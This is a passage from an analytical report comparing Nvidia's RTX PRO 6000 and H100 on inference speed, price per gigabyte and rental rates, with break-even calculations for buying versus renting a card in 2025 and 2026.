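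The RTX PRO 6000's lead is more likely due to its extra 16 GB of memory than to its hardware for 4-bit arithmetic, which Trifonov credits. The model was in AWQ, a format that stores only the parameters at 4 bits and does the arithmetic at higher precision, so the 4-bit hardware would not have helped much. The lead is also small. When eight cards each ran their own copy of the model, the RTX PRO 6000 machine processed 15,713 tokens a second, and Trifonov's cost figures imply that the H100 machine was more than 20% faster.

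The H100 has a larger advantage on models that need several cards. H100s in a server exchange data over NVLink, a fast direct connection between chips. The RTX PRO 6000 has no NVLink, so it uses PCI Express, the ordinary connection for expansion cards. When Trifonov ran the 8-bit version of GLM-4.6 across eight cards of each type, the H100s were nearly three times as fast.

| Test | RTX PRO 6000, tokens a second | H100, tokens a second | RTX PRO 6000 at $8,565 | RTX PRO 6000 at $16,000 | H100 at $30,000 |
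|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, 4 bits, one card | 3,140 | 2,987 | $2.73 | $5.10 | $10.04 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B, 4 bits, eight cards | about 4,500 | about 5,900 | $15 | $28 | $41 |
| GLM-4.6, 8 bits, eight cards | about 2,700 | about 7,900 | $25 | $47 | $31 |

The last three columns give the price of the cards divided by their speed in tokens per second. The H100 price is Trifonov's estimate from November 2025, and the eight-card speeds come from the log or from the published costs per token.

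At $8,565 each, eight RTX PRO 6000s provided more speed per dollar on GLM-4.6 than eight H100s, despite being much slower. At $16,000 each, they provide less, unless an H100 now costs more than about $47,000. For the other two models, the RTX PRO 6000 still provides more speed per dollar, but its advantage is much smaller. A complete H100 server costs more than its cards alone, and including that extra cost would narrow or possibly close the gap for GLM-4.6.

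Software written for data-center chips doesn't always run well on the workstation card. According to *XFP* (2026), a paper on compressing models, a program can give each group of threads 228 KB of fast on-chip memory on an H100 but only 99 KB on the RTX PRO 6000. In the paper's most accurate 4-bit method, the smaller memory reduces the longest row of numbers the program can process in one piece from about 32,000 to 8,000. Splitting longer rows avoids the limit but makes the calculation 10% to 20% slower.

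*Real-World Performance on 4x RTX PRO 6000 (SM120)*, a user's post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports similar trouble, with only 50.5 tokens a second from a large mixture-of-experts model on four cards. The user was running a preview version of vLLM, whose direct method for NVFP4 did not work on this chip, and had to fall back on a method that does the arithmetic at 16 bits. This is one person's experience, and later versions may have fixed the problem.

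More thorough independent measurements are scarce. The research firm SemiAnalysis runs a public benchmark based on real coding sessions, but its comparison of the RTX PRO 6000 and the H100 on Qwen 3.5 397B has results only for the H100.

### Nvidia's claim of three times the price-performance

In an August 2025 press release for servers with the RTX PRO 6000, NVIDIA (2025) claimed that its model Llama Nemotron Super delivered "up to 3x price performance" on one card compared with H100s. But the RTX PRO 6000 ran the model in the 4-bit format NVFP4, while the H100 ran it in the 8-bit format FP8. Halving the number of bits roughly halves the data the card must read for each token, which almost cancels the H100's advantage in bandwidth. The H100 cannot do 4-bit arithmetic directly, but it can store parameters at 4 bits, as it did in Trifonov's tests.

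Nvidia did not publish the speeds or prices behind the claim, so outsiders cannot recompute it exactly. If Nvidia assumed a card price of about $8,565 and nothing else has changed, the advantage would now be at most 1.6 times.

Trifonov's single-card test is a fairer comparison because both cards ran the same 4-bit model. At $8,565, the RTX PRO 6000 provided 3.7 times as much speed per dollar of purchase price as the H100. At $16,000, it provides twice as much as the H100. Nvidia's figure was therefore plausible in 2025 for a model that fits on one card. It was never a good guide for models that need eight cards, such as GLM-4.6, where the RTX PRO 6000's advantage was only about 1.2 times even at the old price.

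### Other ways to get 96 GB

Some buyers care less about speed than about being able to load a large model at all. For them, the price per gigabyte of memory is the better measure.

| Cards with 96 GB in total | Cost in 2025 | Per GB | Cost in late 2026 | Per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 RTX PRO 6000 | $8,565 | $89 | $16,000 | $167 |
| 3 RTX 5090s | $8,250 | $86 | $19,797 | $206 |
| 3 RTX PRO 4500s | about $7,650 | $80 | $12,300 | $128 |
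| 4 RTX PRO 4000s | about $6,050 | $63 | $12,000 | $125 |

The 2026 prices of the smaller RTX PRO cards are from B&H's Cyber Week sale. At B&H's regular prices, three RTX PRO 4500s cost $15,000 and four RTX PRO 4000s cost $14,000, still less than one RTX PRO 6000.

The price increase changed the order of only the RTX PRO 6000 and the RTX 5090, and only recently. Three RTX 5090s cost less than one RTX PRO 6000 at $16,000 if each costs less than $5,333. The RTX 5090 was below that price in early September, at $5,090, and could be again if the decline that began in late November continues.

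The smaller RTX PRO cards were the cheapest of these options at both dates, but they are slower. The RTX PRO 4500 has half the memory bandwidth of the RTX PRO 6000. If three of them take turns running an 8-bit, 70-billion-parameter model, a single user gets at most about 13 tokens a second, compared with 26 on the RTX PRO 6000. Software can also split each layer so that all the cards work at once, but then they must exchange data over PCI Express for every layer.

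Nvidia also sells a cheaper alternative, the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer whose processor and graphics chip share one pool of memory. Mujtaba gave its price in mid-2026 as $4,699 with 128 GB, or $37 per gigabyte for a complete computer. The Spark generated 24.4 tokens per second in the MiniMax test, about a fifth of the RTX PRO 6000's speed. Its price was $193 for each token per second, compared with $135 for the RTX PRO 6000 at $16,000. The Spark was a much cheaper way to run such a model, but the RTX PRO 6000 provided more speed per dollar, even after adding several thousand dollars for a computer to put it in.

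The Spark has since become less attractive. In October, Nvidia introduced a version with only 64 GB that starts at $4,999 (Kampman, 2026, *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline*). That is $300 more than the 128 GB version cost a few months earlier. Nvidia halved the memory because it was struggling to keep the computer near its launch price (Funk, 2026, *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases*). Its memory still costs less than half as much per gigabyte as the RTX PRO 6000's, at $78, but it cannot hold a model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits.

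Cards from AMD and Intel cost much less per gigabyte of memory than the RTX PRO 6000. AMD's workstation card, the Radeon AI PRO R9700, launched in 2025 at $1,299 with 32 GB, and Intel's Arc Pro B60 cost around $600 with 24 GB. At those prices, 96 GB would have cost about $3,900 from AMD and $2,400 from Intel. Prices have probably risen a lot since. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that consumer graphics cards had become 35% more expensive in three months, and that AMD's were rising faster than Nvidia's. But even at twice their launch prices, both cards would cost less than half as much per gigabyte as the RTX PRO 6000.

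Buyers of AMD's R9700 give up speed and convenience. The card reads its memory at 640 GB/s, just over a third of the RTX PRO 6000's rate. Most AI software also works first, and often best, on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. That matters more to developers who need to write or adapt code than to people who want to run a popular model in a program that already supports AMD.

Apple's Mac Studio is similar to the DGX Spark. In March 2025, Apple sold a version with 96 GB of shared memory for $3,999, less than half the price of an RTX PRO 6000 at the time. Its memory bandwidth of 819 GB/s limits an 8-bit model with 70 billion parameters to about 12 tokens a second, which is slow but usable for one person. Long prompts are a bigger problem because the Mac has far less computing power than the RTX PRO 6000. It also cannot run CUDA programs.

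People who need only small models have little reason to pay for 96 GB of memory. La Fabrique AI's *Blackwell GPUs for Local LLMs* (2026) tested eight models in February and found that a $950 RTX 5070 Ti, a gaming card with 16 GB, produced four to seven times as many tokens per dollar as the RTX PRO 6000. It recommended the cheaper card for models with fewer than 12 billion parameters.

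## Rental prices and the choice between buying and renting

The rental price of an RTX PRO 6000 has risen much less than its purchase price. Runpod, a company that rents out graphics cards, charged $2.09 an hour in November 2025 and $2.49 a year later, an increase of 19%. The card's purchase price rose 87% over roughly the same period. Renting has therefore become the better choice for more people, although someone who runs a card day and night can still recover its price within a year.

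### What rents can reveal about the price

Rental companies have already paid for the cards they bought in 2025, so a higher rent on those cards suggests that demand for computing has grown, unless the price of new cards has pushed the rent up. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) argues that owners of installed hardware will accept a low rent because their alternative is to leave the machine idle, and that the most they can charge is slightly less than it would cost the customer to produce the same hour of computing. When new cards become more expensive, that maximum rises, and owners of old cards can charge more even if their own costs haven't changed.

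Competitors' higher card costs could explain all of Runpod's increase of $0.40 an hour. A competitor that buys a card at $16,000 instead of $8,565 has to recover another $7,435. At $0.40 an hour, that takes about 18,600 hours, or a little over two years of continuous rental. Rent rose by a much smaller percentage than the card's price because the card is only one of the costs of an hour of computing. Akash Network, which runs a marketplace for rented computing, also notes that higher hardware costs raise hourly rates, but not one for one.

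The number of cards that customers rent helps separate the two causes, because customers should rent fewer cards if rents are rising only because of higher replacement costs. Rentals of the A100, a data-center card from 2020, rose instead. Ornn Data (2026), in *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, found that customers were renting 74% of the listed A100s in March 2026 and 90% in September. The number listed grew by 13% over those six months, so customers were renting about 37% more A100s even though the rental price had risen by 20%.

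This is good evidence of growing demand for computing, including on old cards. Some of that demand may have come from customers who couldn't get newer cards or found them too expensive. The figures cover only cards available on demand, so they may include some previously rented out under long contracts.

### Hourly rates for the RTX PRO 6000

Rental companies offer three main kinds of rate. On-demand customers can start whenever a card is free and stop whenever they like. Reserved customers commit to months or years in exchange for a lower rate. Interruptible rentals, often called spot, are usually the cheapest, but the provider can take the card back at short notice.

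| Date | Provider | Kind of rate | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Runpod | On-demand | $2.09 |
| June 2026 | DataCrunch (now Verda) | On-demand | $1.89 |
| June 2026 | DataCrunch (now Verda) | Interruptible | $0.66 |
| June 2026 | Hyperstack | On-demand | $1.80 |
| June 2026 | Hyperstack | Interruptible | $1.44 |
| September 2026 | Massed Compute | On-demand | $2.19 |
| November 2026 | Vast.ai | Marketplace, typical | $1.46 |
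| November 2026 | Nebius | On-demand | $1.80 |
| November 2026 | Runpod | On-demand | $2.49 |
| November 2026 | CoreWeave | On-demand, eight cards | $2.50 |
| November 2026 | Amazon | On-demand | $3.36 |
| November 2026 | Google | On-demand | $4.50 |
| November 2026 | Microsoft | On-demand, two cards | $5.50 |

The 2025 rate comes from CloudRift's *RTX PRO 6000 vs Datacenter GPUs*, which already described it as inflated by limited availability. The June rates come from the comparison sites gpucloudprices.pages.dev (*Cheapest RTX PRO 6000 cloud GPU prices*, 2026) and gpu-cost.pages.dev (*NVIDIA RTX 6000 Ada rental price per hour*, 2026). Massed Compute published its own rate in *When to use an RTX PRO 4500* (Mills, 2026). The Vast.ai rate is for the Workstation Edition and comes from overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*. Peterson collected the other November rates.

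Peterson also tracked the average on-demand rate at nine providers from 5 August to 9 November. It rose 2.4%, from $3.19 to $3.27. The rate hardly moved when Nvidia raised the card's price to $16,000 around 12 August, and was still $3.20 at the end of September.

Most of the nine providers seem to have left their rates alone. An $0.08 rise in the average means that the nine rates together rose by about $0.72, and Runpod's increase on 9 October accounts for $0.40 of that. Peterson found no other change in list prices. Most of the remaining $0.32 probably came from Vast.ai, a marketplace where the owners of the machines set their own prices. If so, its rate rose from about $1.40 to $1.72, a similar percentage increase to Runpod's. (Peterson's $1.72 is higher than the $1.46 in the table because it covers only verified hosts in the United States and Canada and includes storage.)

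Demand can rise while list prices stay the same, because a provider can run out of cards without raising its rate. Many providers did this in early 2026, when, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of card.

Rental rates also help explain how Nvidia could raise its price so much. Assuming customers rented a card 70% of the time, it brought in about $12,800 a year at Runpod's 2025 rate, about 50% more than the $8,565 the card cost. At $2.49 an hour, it brings in about $15,300, nearly the new price. Rental companies also pay for servers, electricity, buildings and staff, though they may get bulk discounts on cards. Even so, in 2025 they could evidently have paid far more than $8,565 for a card and still made money. That supports scarcity pricing as an explanation, because Nvidia had room to raise the price regardless of memory costs.

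### Rents for the H100

The H100's rental price has risen faster, but the available figures measure different things.

| Date | Kind of rate | H100 price per hour |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | One-year contract | $1.70 |
| November 2025 | Runpod, on-demand | $2.69 |
| March 2026 | One-year contract | $2.35 |
| Early August 2026 | Ornn's market rate | $2.69 |
| Early September 2026 | Ornn's market rate | $3.28 |
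| Mid-October 2026 | Index of actual transactions | $2.74 |
| Mid-October 2026 | Median advertised rate | $3.53 |
| November 2026 | Thunder Compute, on-demand | $3.20 |

The contract rental prices tracked by SemiAnalysis rose 38% in five months. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* attributes a similar rise to higher memory costs and a surge in demand. Memory costs can raise the rental price of H100s that are already installed only by making them more expensive to replace.

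H100 rents rose 22% between early August and early September, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), which links the rise to companies that couldn't get enough of Nvidia's newer chips. The article also notes that the rate ranged from roughly $2.50 to more than $3 within those 30 days, so the size of the rise depends heavily on the dates chosen. H100 rents were still rising at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

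Advertised rates can be well above what customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a transaction price 22% below the median advertised rate. The table above lists only advertised rates for the RTX PRO 6000, so if the same is true of that card, renting it costs less than those rates.

Longer contracts also cost less per hour. Ornn Data estimated in August that the hourly price of an H100 was 14% lower on a one-year contract than on a one-month contract, and 40% lower on a five-year contract. These figures are analysts' estimates rather than actual offers.

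### How many hours it takes to break even

Buying a card becomes cheaper than renting one after:

hours = (purchase price − resale value) ÷ (hourly rent − hourly cost of running your own card)

Suppose the rent is Runpod's $2.49 and the card later sells for half of what it cost. At an assumed electricity price of $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, a card that draws 600 W costs $0.12 an hour to run. Each hour of use then saves $2.37 in rent. At $16,000, the break-even point is:

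($16,000 − $8,000) ÷ ($2.49 − $0.12) = 3,376 hours

That is 4.6 months of continuous use. At a price of $8,565, the break-even point would be 1,807 hours, or two and a half months. But a buyer in 2025 faced a rent of $2.09 and needed 2,174 hours to break even, so the break-even point has risen by 55%, less than the 87% rise in the card's price.

The answer depends heavily on the resale value and on how often the owner uses the card.

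| Resale value | Break-even at $8,565 | Break-even at $16,000 | Time to break even at $16,000, 2,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters of the price | 904 hours | 1,688 hours | 10 months |
| Half of the price | 1,807 hours | 3,376 hours | 1.7 years |
| Nothing | 3,614 hours | 6,751 hours | 3.4 years |

The last column assumes eight hours of use on each of 250 working days. The break-even point also depends on the rent. If a $16,000 card resells for half its price, buying it breaks even after 2,469 hours compared with renting from Amazon at $3.36 an hour, and after 5,970 hours compared with the typical Vast.ai rate.

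A card loses value as it ages, so an occasional user who takes years to break even will also get less when selling it. If the card loses the same amount each year and is worthless after six years, a $16,000 card loses $2,667 a year. Buying is then cheaper than renting for anyone who uses the card for more than 1,125 hours a year, or about 22 hours a week. When the card cost $8,565, the threshold was about 12 hours a week.

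Assuming that rents decline steadily over six years may be too pessimistic. Sternstein (2026), in *Charts of the Week*, found that rents in Ornn's data were 9% to 143% higher than such a decline would imply, depending on the card. But A100 and H100 rents had spent more time below the implied level than above it, and most of the recovery came after April 2026. Sternstein was writing for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

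Used RTX PRO 6000s have held their value so far. In November, sellers were asking at least $17,464, according to Peterson, more than Nvidia's price for a new card. These are asking prices for a small number of cards, but anyone who bought at $8,565 and can sell for at least that much has already done better than by renting. Buying at $16,000 is riskier, because new cards could become cheaper when the memory shortage ends, and used prices would fall with them.

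### What the calculation leaves out

The formula covers only the card, while rent also pays for the computer around it. Massed Compute's $2.19 an hour includes 16 virtual processor cores and 144 GiB of main memory. If a buyer needs a new computer, at a hypothetical $3,000 with no resale value, the break-even point rises by 1,266 hours. Tying up $16,000 at 5% interest also costs $800 a year, as much as the owner saves in 338 hours of use.

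Peterson estimates that buying a $16,000 card breaks even with renting after 7 to 13 months of continuous use, not counting resale value, electricity or the cost of the computer. Peterson writes for Thunder Compute, which rents out H100s and so benefits when readers decide not to buy. IntuitionLabs includes power, cooling and networking in its estimate for an H100, and puts the break-even point at 18 to 24 months of heavy use.

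Amazon and Vast.ai charge renters separately for data transfer. Amazon's rate is $0.09 per gigabyte for data that leaves its cloud, after the first 100 GB each month. Customers who don't need a whole RTX PRO 6000 can rent part of one or a smaller card. Google offers an eighth of a card for $0.56 an hour, and Massed Compute rents out the 32 GB RTX PRO 4500 for $0.92 an hour, less than half its rate for the RTX PRO 6000.

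Some people would buy a card even if renting were cheaper. a16z recommends owning a server because there is no data leakage and nobody can limit the owner's usage. A hospital or law firm may care more about privacy than about a few thousand dollars. Guaranteed access matters most in a shortage like the one in early 2026, when a customer willing to pay the on-demand rate might still not have found an available card. But buyers may also have to wait, as IntuitionLabs reports that delivery times for Nvidia's professional Blackwell cards had reached three to seven months by early 2026.

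### Effects on buyers and system makers

Renting from Runpod has clearly become more expensive since August. A customer who rents a card for 40 hours a week now pays $16 more a week, or about $830 more a year.

The total price increase is much larger for people who want several cards. a16z built a workstation with four Max-Q cards, partly to train and fine-tune models with up to tens of billions of parameters. Four of those cards cost about $34,200 at Connection's 2025 price and $65,200 at B&H's sale price in December 2026. A large investment firm can probably afford the difference, but a hypothetical university group with a fixed equipment grant of $35,000 could have bought four cards in 2025 and can now buy only two.

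Some companies that build AI servers may have turned to gaming cards, although the evidence that they bought RTX 5090s in bulk is doubtful. The license for Nvidia's driver software has prohibited such use since 2017, according to *RTX 5090s are going for as much as $9000* (Amir, 2026). If the reports are true, the companies more likely bought gaming cards because they couldn't get enough professional ones than because of price. At $9,000, an RTX 5090 costs more per gigabyte of memory than an RTX PRO 6000 and is slightly worse value even for the 30-billion-parameter model in Trifonov's test.

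It is unclear how much of the increase workstation makers have passed on to customers. Comparing the price of the same Dell or Lenovo model before June and after August would show this. Canceled orders and purchasing records would be the most useful evidence for universities, film studios and small AI companies, because shop listings and rental rates do not show who decided not to buy.
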